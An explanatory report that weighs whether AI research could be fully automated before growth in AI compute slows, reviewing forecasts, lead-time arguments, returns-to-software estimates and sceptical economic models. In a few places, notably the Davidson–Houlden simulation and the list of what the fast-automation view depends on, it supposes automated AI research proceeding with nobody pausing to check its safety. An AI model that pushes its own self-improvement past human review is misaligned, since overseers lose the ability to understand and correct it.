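# Whether AI research could be automated before compute growth slows

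## What the question asks, and when compute growth is expected to slow

The question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do AI research on their own before growth in computing power, or compute, slows. AI systems do a growing share of that research, and some developers plan to have them do all of it. Developers have improved AI largely by using more compute and by finding software that gets more out of it. The compute used for the largest models has grown several-fold a year since about 2010. Many analysts expect that growth to slow around 2030, as the chips, electricity and money for each further increase become harder to obtain.

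The order matters because research and compute reinforce each other. If automation comes first, developers will have a fast-growing supply of chips to run the automated researchers and test their ideas, and those ideas could make the next generation of automated researchers better. If the slowdown comes first, people will have to finish automating research with a supply of chips that no longer multiplies every year, and automation could come much later. But the order may matter less than it seems, because automated researchers need chips for their experiments just as human ones do, and might stall without enough of them.

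### Compute, software and effective compute

Analysts measure compute in chips or in arithmetic operations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert a mix of chips to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They measure the compute used in a single training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

AI developers use their chips for training, experiments and inference. Training compute produces the models that are released or deployed, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs the finished models, for customers or for the developer's own research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. Customer demand puts pressure on them to shift compute from research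 to serving customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Raw operations are an imperfect guide to how much work a stock of chips can do. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) rose 4.6-fold in a year, while compute rose 2.6-fold.

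Software progress means improvement in algorithms, data and training methods that gets more capability from the same compute. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, each chip can do what previously took three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain.

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and software triples what each unit of it can do:

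4 × 3 = 12-fold growth in effective compute a year

log₁₀ 12 = 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Forecasters like the unit because it lets them add growth rates instead of multiplying them. Four years at this pace would raise effective compute about 20,000-fold.

The two rates are illustrative, and later calculations reuse them. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by Benjamin Todd for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the same two. The compute rate is the more certain one. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For software, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. If compute grew fourfold, effective compute would therefore grow 8- to 24-fold a year.

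### From partial to full automation

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, arranges the tasks in four levels, from lowest to highest. The first is engineering, which covers coding, debugging and managing clusters of chips. The second is conducting experiments, including analyzing the data. The third is ideation, which covers proposing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The fourth is strategy, which covers setting the direction and priorities.

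Automation is partial as long as human researchers still add something that matters, and full when they add almost nothing. Full automation therefore requires AI to do the highest-level work, such as ideation and strategy, which is the hardest to observe. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for either, and warned that evidence about them may not appear until shortly before full automation.

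Partial automation has two measures that are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of human researchers, while research speedup is the factor by which software progress goes faster than before. Labour uplift can be much smaller than the speedup on a single task. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an engineer who codes ten times as fast but spends only half the job on coding gets roughly twice as much done overall (strictly 1.8 times, since the other half takes as long as before). Research speedup can be lower still, because writing code faster doesn't shorten an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week.

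How much lower depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour and experiment compute can replace each other. If it is high, a large number of AI researchers could make up for scarce chips, but if it is low, most of them would be waiting for compute. The elasticity also affects whether a software feedback loop can sustain itself, with better AI continuing to improve AI software, and so producing still better AI, without additional chips.

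### Why growth should slow

A compute slowdown is a lasting fall in the yearly growth rate of AI compute. The amount of compute would go on rising.

One cause of the expected slowdown is money. *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends continue, the clusters that train the leading models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of present US gross domestic product. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimated that the combined capital spending of the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Further expansion would then depend on lenders and shareholders, or on AI revenue growing fast enough to cover the cost.

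Chips may run short even if there is enough money to buy them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. It used to devote most of its most advanced capacity to phone chips, so it could quickly make more AI chips by shifting capacity to them. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, and after one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. The factories need lithography machines, which only ASML makes. On a pessimistic estimate, ASML could supply only enough machines to raise world chip output by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, AI compute would then grow by about half each year.

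In the worked example, if compute grows 1.5-fold a year and software still grows threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude instead of 1.08. Two years' progress at the earlier rate would then take about 3.3 years. 80,000 Hours says three to five years, and the upper part of that range makes sense if software progress also slows, which it probably would with less compute for experiments.

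Electricity looks like a softer limit. By the same article's figures, AI chips sold at the present rate would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take that to at least 40%. The country would have to build a lot of power plants. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the going price.

Another reason for growth in training compute to slow is that it has been outpacing growth in the stock of chips. *AI in 2030* projects 2.3-fold yearly growth in installed capacity, compared with four- to fivefold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs. This can continue for a while because one such run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But at those rates, a single run would need every leading AI chip in the world within five to seven years, and well before then training would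 cut into the compute available for customers and experiments.

### Longer building times

The most specific argument about dates comes from an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. Because returns on AI are uncertain and the sums are enormous, investors don't fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They fund a step of perhaps tenfold, wait to see what the resulting product can earn, and then decide on the next step. The lead time between planning a project and deploying its product therefore determines how fast expansion proceeds, and it gets longer as the steps get bigger.

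| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

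From the first row to the last, the cost rises by a factor of about ten thousand and the lead time by about four and a half years. This gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Epoch AI applies the rule to OpenAI, whose spending on compute rose 2.2-fold, from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. Its stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion. If growth continued at 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times move that to around 2035. The delay is five years, even though going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two factors of ten, because every round of investment starts later than it otherwise would and the added waits accumulate. With these delays, growth in the value of the stock would average about 1.5-fold a year over the decade.

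This argument is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. The essay's main estimate is that each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, but its caveats give a figure of eight months, or possibly four. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's earning power before it is deployed. Epoch AI says automation could also speed up construction, though it calls this very speculative, and it still expects a slowdown.

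*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from the same organisation, can seem to contradict this. It finds that current trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all feasibly continue to 2030, when the largest models would use a thousand times the training compute of those at the time of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls exponential growth in these inputs technically feasible until around 2030.

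*AI in 2030* calls the trend feasible because it finds no obstacle that would rule it out, provided that investment keeps growing. The lead-time essay predicts that investment will not keep growing at the same rate. The two also measure different things, since *AI in 2030* is about training compute and lead times affect a company's whole stock of chips. The essay expects training runs to grow fivefold a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that stock. Both could therefore be right, because training compute could stay on trend for some years after the total stock has fallen behind its own trend. *AI in 2030* also lists substantial automation of research and development among the things that could break the trend, so its baseline does not settle whether AI research could be automated before compute growth slows.

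Other estimates fall in the same few years. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that compute growth will start to slow after 2028, and notes that OpenAI's forecasts roughly match Epoch AI's simple model of lead times. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) say it is unclear whether compute can keep growing at its current pace through 2030, and they use OpenAI's projection as their slower-growth scenario.

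### Chip sales up to late 2026

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026. That drop is a poor guide to the slowdown forecasters have in mind, because 2023 was exceptional. Epoch AI describes a surge in capacity after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by the new H100 chip. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

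These figures are for sales, which add to the stock. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the rush of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to about the same rate, and Li's figure of 2.6-fold for the latest year suggests that it is already close.

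Individual sites have kept growing too. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This is only weak evidence against the lead-time argument, because longer lead times affect growth after a delay, and many of the sites now opening result from decisions made a year or more ago.

### Where the idea of a race came from

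The idea of a race between AI progress and its own inputs owes much to *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay by a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner had once been sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the full job of an AI researcher or engineer, was especially likely to arrive this decade. He changed his mind when he began to think in orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of calendar years. Because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, he argued for spreading the uncertainty over orders of magnitude, and effective compute was growing at a very uneven rate. He estimated that it would grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4 and more than ten over the decade, whereas Moore's law at its best had delivered 1 to 1.5 a decade.

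Much of that speed came from gains that developers can make only once. Spending can go from a million dollars on a model to a cluster worth $100 billion or a trillion, but after that it can rise only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers can specialise their products for AI only once, and talented people can move into AI research only until most of them already work there. If these gains did not produce AGI within five to ten years, Aschenbrenner expected "a long, slow slog". If they did, automated researchers could compress a decade of software progress into a year or less. He listed limited compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but judged that none would definitively slow that progress.

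Todd's article for 80,000 Hours, which first appeared in March 2025 and which he updated in October 2026, describes this as a race against two deadlines. AI has to earn enough to pay for the next round of training before developers can no longer afford it, and it has to start contributing to research before they run out of people to hire. Hiring becomes a limit because each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that growth many more times. Todd expects the race to be decided around 2028 to 2032. If AI capable of contributing to AI research has not arrived by then, he expects its chance of arriving in any given year to fall substantially.

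Both versions depend on how sharply growth drops at the end, and the lead-time argument weakens the starker one. Aschenbrenner's ten orders of magnitude include growth from clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. If the trillion-dollar cluster comes in 2035 instead, somewhat less growth happens this decade than he counted and somewhat more happens in the next. Missing the first deadline then matters less.

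## The view that automated research comes first and makes compute limits matter less

Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated before compute growth slows, and early enough that the slowdown hardly matters. Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden have made the most detailed case for this at Forethought, a research organisation. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has built its own model of the same process.

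This view rests on three premises. The first is that AI will take over AI research while compute is still growing fast. The second is that the automated researchers will then improve the software they run on, so progress will continue, and may accelerate, without more chips. The third is that these gains will exceed the progress lost to slower chip growth.

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That would be before most estimates of when compute growth slows. The biggest reason for their forecast is an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

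### How the software feedback loop works

The loop starts with a newly trained model. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so once training ends, the developer can run a very large number of copies on the same chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips behind a leading model of the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

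Suppose each copy of an AI model can do the work of a good researcher. The developer puts many copies to work on model architectures, training algorithms, data, and the tools that let a model act as an agent. If the copies find a way to halve the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. If they find a better way to train, the next model is more capable and each copy does better research. In both cases the developer gains research labour without buying more chips, and can use it to look for the next improvement.

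The first automated researchers may need a lot of compute to run. If a copy must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson accept that this could happen, but expect the compute needed to fall soon afterwards. They assume that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation would shorten this to a month or two.

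Each new discovery is harder to make than the last, which works against the loop. Progress speeds up if the supply of research labour grows faster than this difficulty, and slows down if it grows more slowly. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that speeds up without additional chips.

### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when the copies improve in another way that is equally useful for research.

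Eth and Davidson give the example of a developer whose chips can run just one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. The pace of later doublings depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each one grows.

| Papers needed, compared with the last doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for each | r |
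|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

If each doubling needs c times as many papers as the last, and the workforce has doubled in the meantime, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × c/2

r = 1 / log₂ c

Progress therefore accelerates at fixed compute when c is below 2, or equivalently when r is above 1. In the bottom row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, when progress in the example becomes infinite. Real software would reach physical limits first.

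Progress can still be fast for a year if r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of about 32-fold in 300 days. Eth and Davidson think AI capacity now grows by roughly this much in a year from software and hardware together. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same total gain takes less than eleven weeks.

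### The evidence for r

Forethought estimates r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of people in the field, which gives an r of 4. The other estimates come from work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
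|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a standard logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the fields Epoch AI studied, but estimates of r for it still range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the estimates for two reasons, each of which might double r. Gains from training methods multiply with gains from fine-tuning and from faster ways of running models, and efficiency figures leave out much of the improvement in what AI can do. After these adjustments, their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

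But all the data come from years when compute was growing, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year and find methods that work only at scales nobody had tried. For a world with fixed compute, Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2. By the formula above, each doubling would take twice as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 30% less time at the top. On this evidence, acceleration is plausible but not clearly the likely outcome.

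In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden reduce this to a median of 1.2. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision, double it for better capabilities, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales to explore, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Several of these adjustments are judgement calls, and an error in one could put the result below 1. They allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

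The correction for scale is disputed because many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) concedes that these innovations count against the view. He considers the effect small because he believes companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for larger training runs to inflate the figures. This is a guess, and he asks companies to publish the data that would test it.

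METR's assessment has made Davidson somewhat more confident. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the loop into three links. He now thinks that better AI adds research labour much faster than he had believed, and that research effort improves AI slightly more. He has changed his mind least about whether extra labour can raise total research effort when compute is fixed. He argues that a twofold speedup rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but that later ones remain plausible.

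### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after full automation with the amount of compute held constant. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. They also assume nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risk.

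Each run of the simulation starts with an initial research speedup of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. After that, every doubling of software changes the time for the next one:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The new term, p, accounts for how researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and share the same compute. At p's median value of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The simulation also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits.

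Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. Matching three years of overall AI progress through software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

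Much of this comes from the initial speedup. At the median, software improves eight times as fast as before, so one year brings eight years of software progress at the old rate, or four years of AI progress. The feedback loop adds little at first because each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last when r is 1.2 and p is 0.3.

If the pace of progress stayed constant after the initial speedup, a developer would need a sixfold speedup to fit three years of progress into one, and a twentyfold speedup to fit ten. Davidson and Houlden's assumed distribution for the initial speedup puts about 60% of its weight above sixfold and 17% above twentyfold. The full simulation gives almost exactly the same probabilities, so the runs in which progress accelerates and the runs in which it fades seem to roughly cancel out.

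The size of the initial speedup therefore deserves as much scrutiny as r, and the evidence for it is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that this much extra labour would make overall progress 2 to 20 times faster, which Davidson and Houlden convert to an average speedup of 10 for software. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the figure rose to 28. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because less capable AI will already have made some of the easier discoveries.

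These figures could all be too high if automated researchers run short of compute for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the shortage would probably slow them only in the later stages, but he puts the chance of gaining five orders of magnitude in under a year at 10–40%.

Davidson and Houlden also tested whether the time needed to train new models would overturn their result. They assumed that whenever software progress doubled in speed, developers would use some of the gains to halve the length of training runs. This hardly changed the odds. In another version, AI sped up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to about 30%. They think it rose because they used more favourable values for r and for the limits in that version.

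If the central result is right, software progress would make up for several years of slower chip growth. Three years of progress at recent rates increases effective compute about a thousandfold, or by three orders of magnitude. In the previous section's worked example, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year on the old trend, and slower chip growth reduces that by 0.43. A developer that gained three orders of magnitude from software in one year would be 1.9 ahead of the old trend, enough to cover more than four years of the shortfall.

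### How far software could improve

A large gain also requires that software can still improve a lot. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations and suppose that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ to train. Training would then have to become four orders of magnitude more efficient to match a person, and they widen this estimate to a range of two to six.

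They think software could improve 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond that. A brain gets very little data for its size, and people spend only a small part of their lives studying what their work requires. Better teaching material would help, and AI algorithms avoid some of the brain's biological constraints. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

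Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had earlier estimated, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude. They estimated smaller gains from hardware, about two orders of magnitude from better chips of the present kind and about five from making more chips with energy captured on Earth. If so, most of the growth available without a new kind of chip or power from space would come from software.

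Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these are the least certain numbers in their argument. The largest efficiency gain they could find was two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. Even if the limits are distant, the acceleration could end early. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on.

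### Tasks that only humans can do

Forethought's calculations cover the period after AI can do every research task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period before that, when some tasks still need people. During this period, AI can contribute more by doing a larger share of the tasks or by producing more with the same compute on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli calls the first capability and the second efficiency.

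Progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, but research is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a developer has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools several estimates and finds that the compute needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies have grown by about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms:

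r for efficiency = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Given how task lengths are distributed, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This puts r for capability at 3.45.

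Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs were chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a clearer result. Estimates of efficiency progress also vary widely. One of the four that Tadepalli pools, which counts only improvements that do not depend on larger training runs, is about 9% a year. Using that estimate alone, with the same growth in staff, would put r at about 0.1.

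Tadepalli's value for efficiency was above 1 in 56% of simulations, close to the 60% that Davidson and Houlden give for their own r. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, since both use the same data on computer vision. But Tadepalli does strengthen the view by showing that progress could accelerate before AI can do every task. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the feedback loop.

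It also treats AI that is better than any human at a task as merely more efficient. That kind of superiority matters most in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group expects faster coding to help less and less as compute for experiments runs short, so it looks to better research taste to get more out of each experiment. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

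With the model's median settings, if only taste improves, each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, but in some others progress stalls and superintelligence isn't reached until more compute is available. These results predate METR's assessment, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

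### If compute is still growing

People who hold this view consider constant compute a conservative assumption. Eth and Davidson argue that compute will probably still be growing when full automation arrives, which makes very rapid progress more likely than their calculations imply. The AI Futures Project includes this growth in its model, so it produces fewer extremely slow outcomes.

More chips would make progress faster, but in Davidson and Houlden's equations steady growth in compute does not affect whether r is above 1. If r is above 1, software progress accelerates even without new chips. If r is below 1, software progress fades unless compute keeps growing, in which case it continues at a steady rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. A compute slowdown would then slow software progress too, even if research were fully automated, and compute limits would matter less only to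 the extent that the initial speedup had already produced a large gain.

Eth and Davidson also argue that the sooner automation comes, the more easy improvements will remain and the more likely r is to still be above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is less sure that late automation would mean slower progress afterwards, because developers would by then have accumulated vast amounts of compute to run automated research on.

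### What the view depends on

- AI systems become able to do nearly all AI research within a few years, before compute growth slows.
- Developers can spare enough chips to run automated researchers in very large numbers.
- The added labour speeds up software progress severalfold even though experiment compute does not grow with it.
- Each doubling of cumulative research effort continues to produce about one doubling of software or more.
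- Any tasks that still need people shrink quickly enough not to set the pace.
- Software can improve by at least several more orders of magnitude on the same chips.
- Neither companies nor governments stop the process to check what the automated researchers are building.

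## The view that research stays tied to compute

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion mostly accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research, but they doubt that this would free research from its need for chips. Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they test it, and the chips needed for testing are already in use.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers already propose 100. Automated researchers might propose 1,000, but the chips could still run only 100. The company gains only if the new researchers pick better experiments, learn more from each one, or find ways to make them smaller.

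Sceptics often conflate this view with two other claims, that ideas get harder to find and that research includes work current AI does badly. These three problems should be kept separate because they have different remedies. More chips would relieve a shortage of experiments. Harder ideas require ever more research effort of every kind, while better models might learn to do the work that AI now does badly.

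### Experiments and the growth of compute

Eth and Davidson concede that past software progress came while compute was growing, so it may have depended on that growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count this as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They measure research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what developers spend on each.

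Suppose staff takes a third of the spending and grows 2.5-fold a year, while chips take two thirds and grow 3.3-fold. These figures roughly match the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect.

growth in research effort = 2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3-fold a year

By one of their estimates, software also improves threefold a year, so the returns to research (r in the previous section) are 1. Someone who counted only staff would get 1.2 from the same figures and would credit researchers with progress that chips helped produce.

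If growth in chips then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, research effort would grow only 1.8-fold, and software progress would eventually slow to match. To keep the old pace, the developer would have to increase research labour twelvefold a year. Automated researchers might supply that for a while, but this calculation assumes that labour can replace chips fairly easily. Epoch AI argued, in a passage that Forethought quotes, that if labour can't do so, a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how soon that would be.

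Experiments and training runs also take time. In the previous section's example of accelerating progress, the doublings came so fast that software became infinitely good after eight months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If each trip took at least a month, at most eight would fit into the eight months, and the total gain would be finite. Growth could still be faster than exponential, though, and fitting ten years of progress into one doesn't require infinite growth.

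### Ideas get harder to find

Even with unlimited chips, research could slow down because people make the easier discoveries first. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of software find the same, unless better AI adds to the research effort.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find this pattern in recent AI research too. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

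Forethought would agree, since its r already accounts for this. The dispute is over whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add research effort, and showing that they get harder doesn't settle it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration. It also argues that the data and models behind such estimates are poor, so sceptics should be as cautious as everyone else.

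### Work that AI does badly

AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce bursts of growth that stall once the parts AI helps less dominate. If a training method has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the method becomes at most twice as efficient. AI should help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and least with work whose results take a lot, such as designing new architectures.

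In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert similarly argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. He expected a year or more of rapid progress, but in March 2026 he found it hard to imagine another big step in language models and thought it unclear what they would master that year besides coding and operating computers. That part of his argument is now out of date, because by October OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

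The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI overtakes people within a few years wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that AI research allows both. This is a good reply to the claim that AI lacks the necessary skills, but a weaker one to the claim that research depends on chips, because checking a proof takes little compute, while checking a training method may occupy a large cluster. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

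### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) combines all three claims into one estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He concludes from the data available in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology.

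For his chart of the loop's strength, Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In their model, strength is the product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another:

loop strength = (software gained from more research effort) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better software)

As with r, the threshold for acceleration is 1. Below it, each round of improvements is smaller than the last. Because the three elasticities multiply, a low value for any one of them can keep the product below 1. A shortage of chips for experiments, for instance, would lower the second elasticity.

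A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. If chips and staff keep growing at a steady rate and the elasticities stay constant, the loop multiplies the steady rate of progress by 1 / (1 − strength).

| Loop strength | Pace of steady progress, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ten times too weak) | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 (five times too weak) | 1.25 times |
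| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

Cunningham and colleagues are less pessimistic than Naam. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts AI models on a common scale. For the loop to sustain itself, a model one point higher on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on reported increases in engineers' output since coding agents launched. By that estimate, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, compared with Naam's 0.1 to 0.2.

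The difference must come from the inputs, and *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) relies heavily on figures from OpenAI for those. The main one is that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens.

This figure is striking, but it measures the loop only indirectly. It counts experiments without regard to their quality, and researchers use tokens for many other things. It also doesn't distinguish between weak AI and a shortage of chips. If OpenAI's clusters were already full, even perfect automated researchers could not have run many more experiments of the same size. The figure is therefore at least as good evidence that experiments limit the pace of research as it is that AI contributes little.

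Naam also cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, since the added help maintained the pace rather than increasing it.

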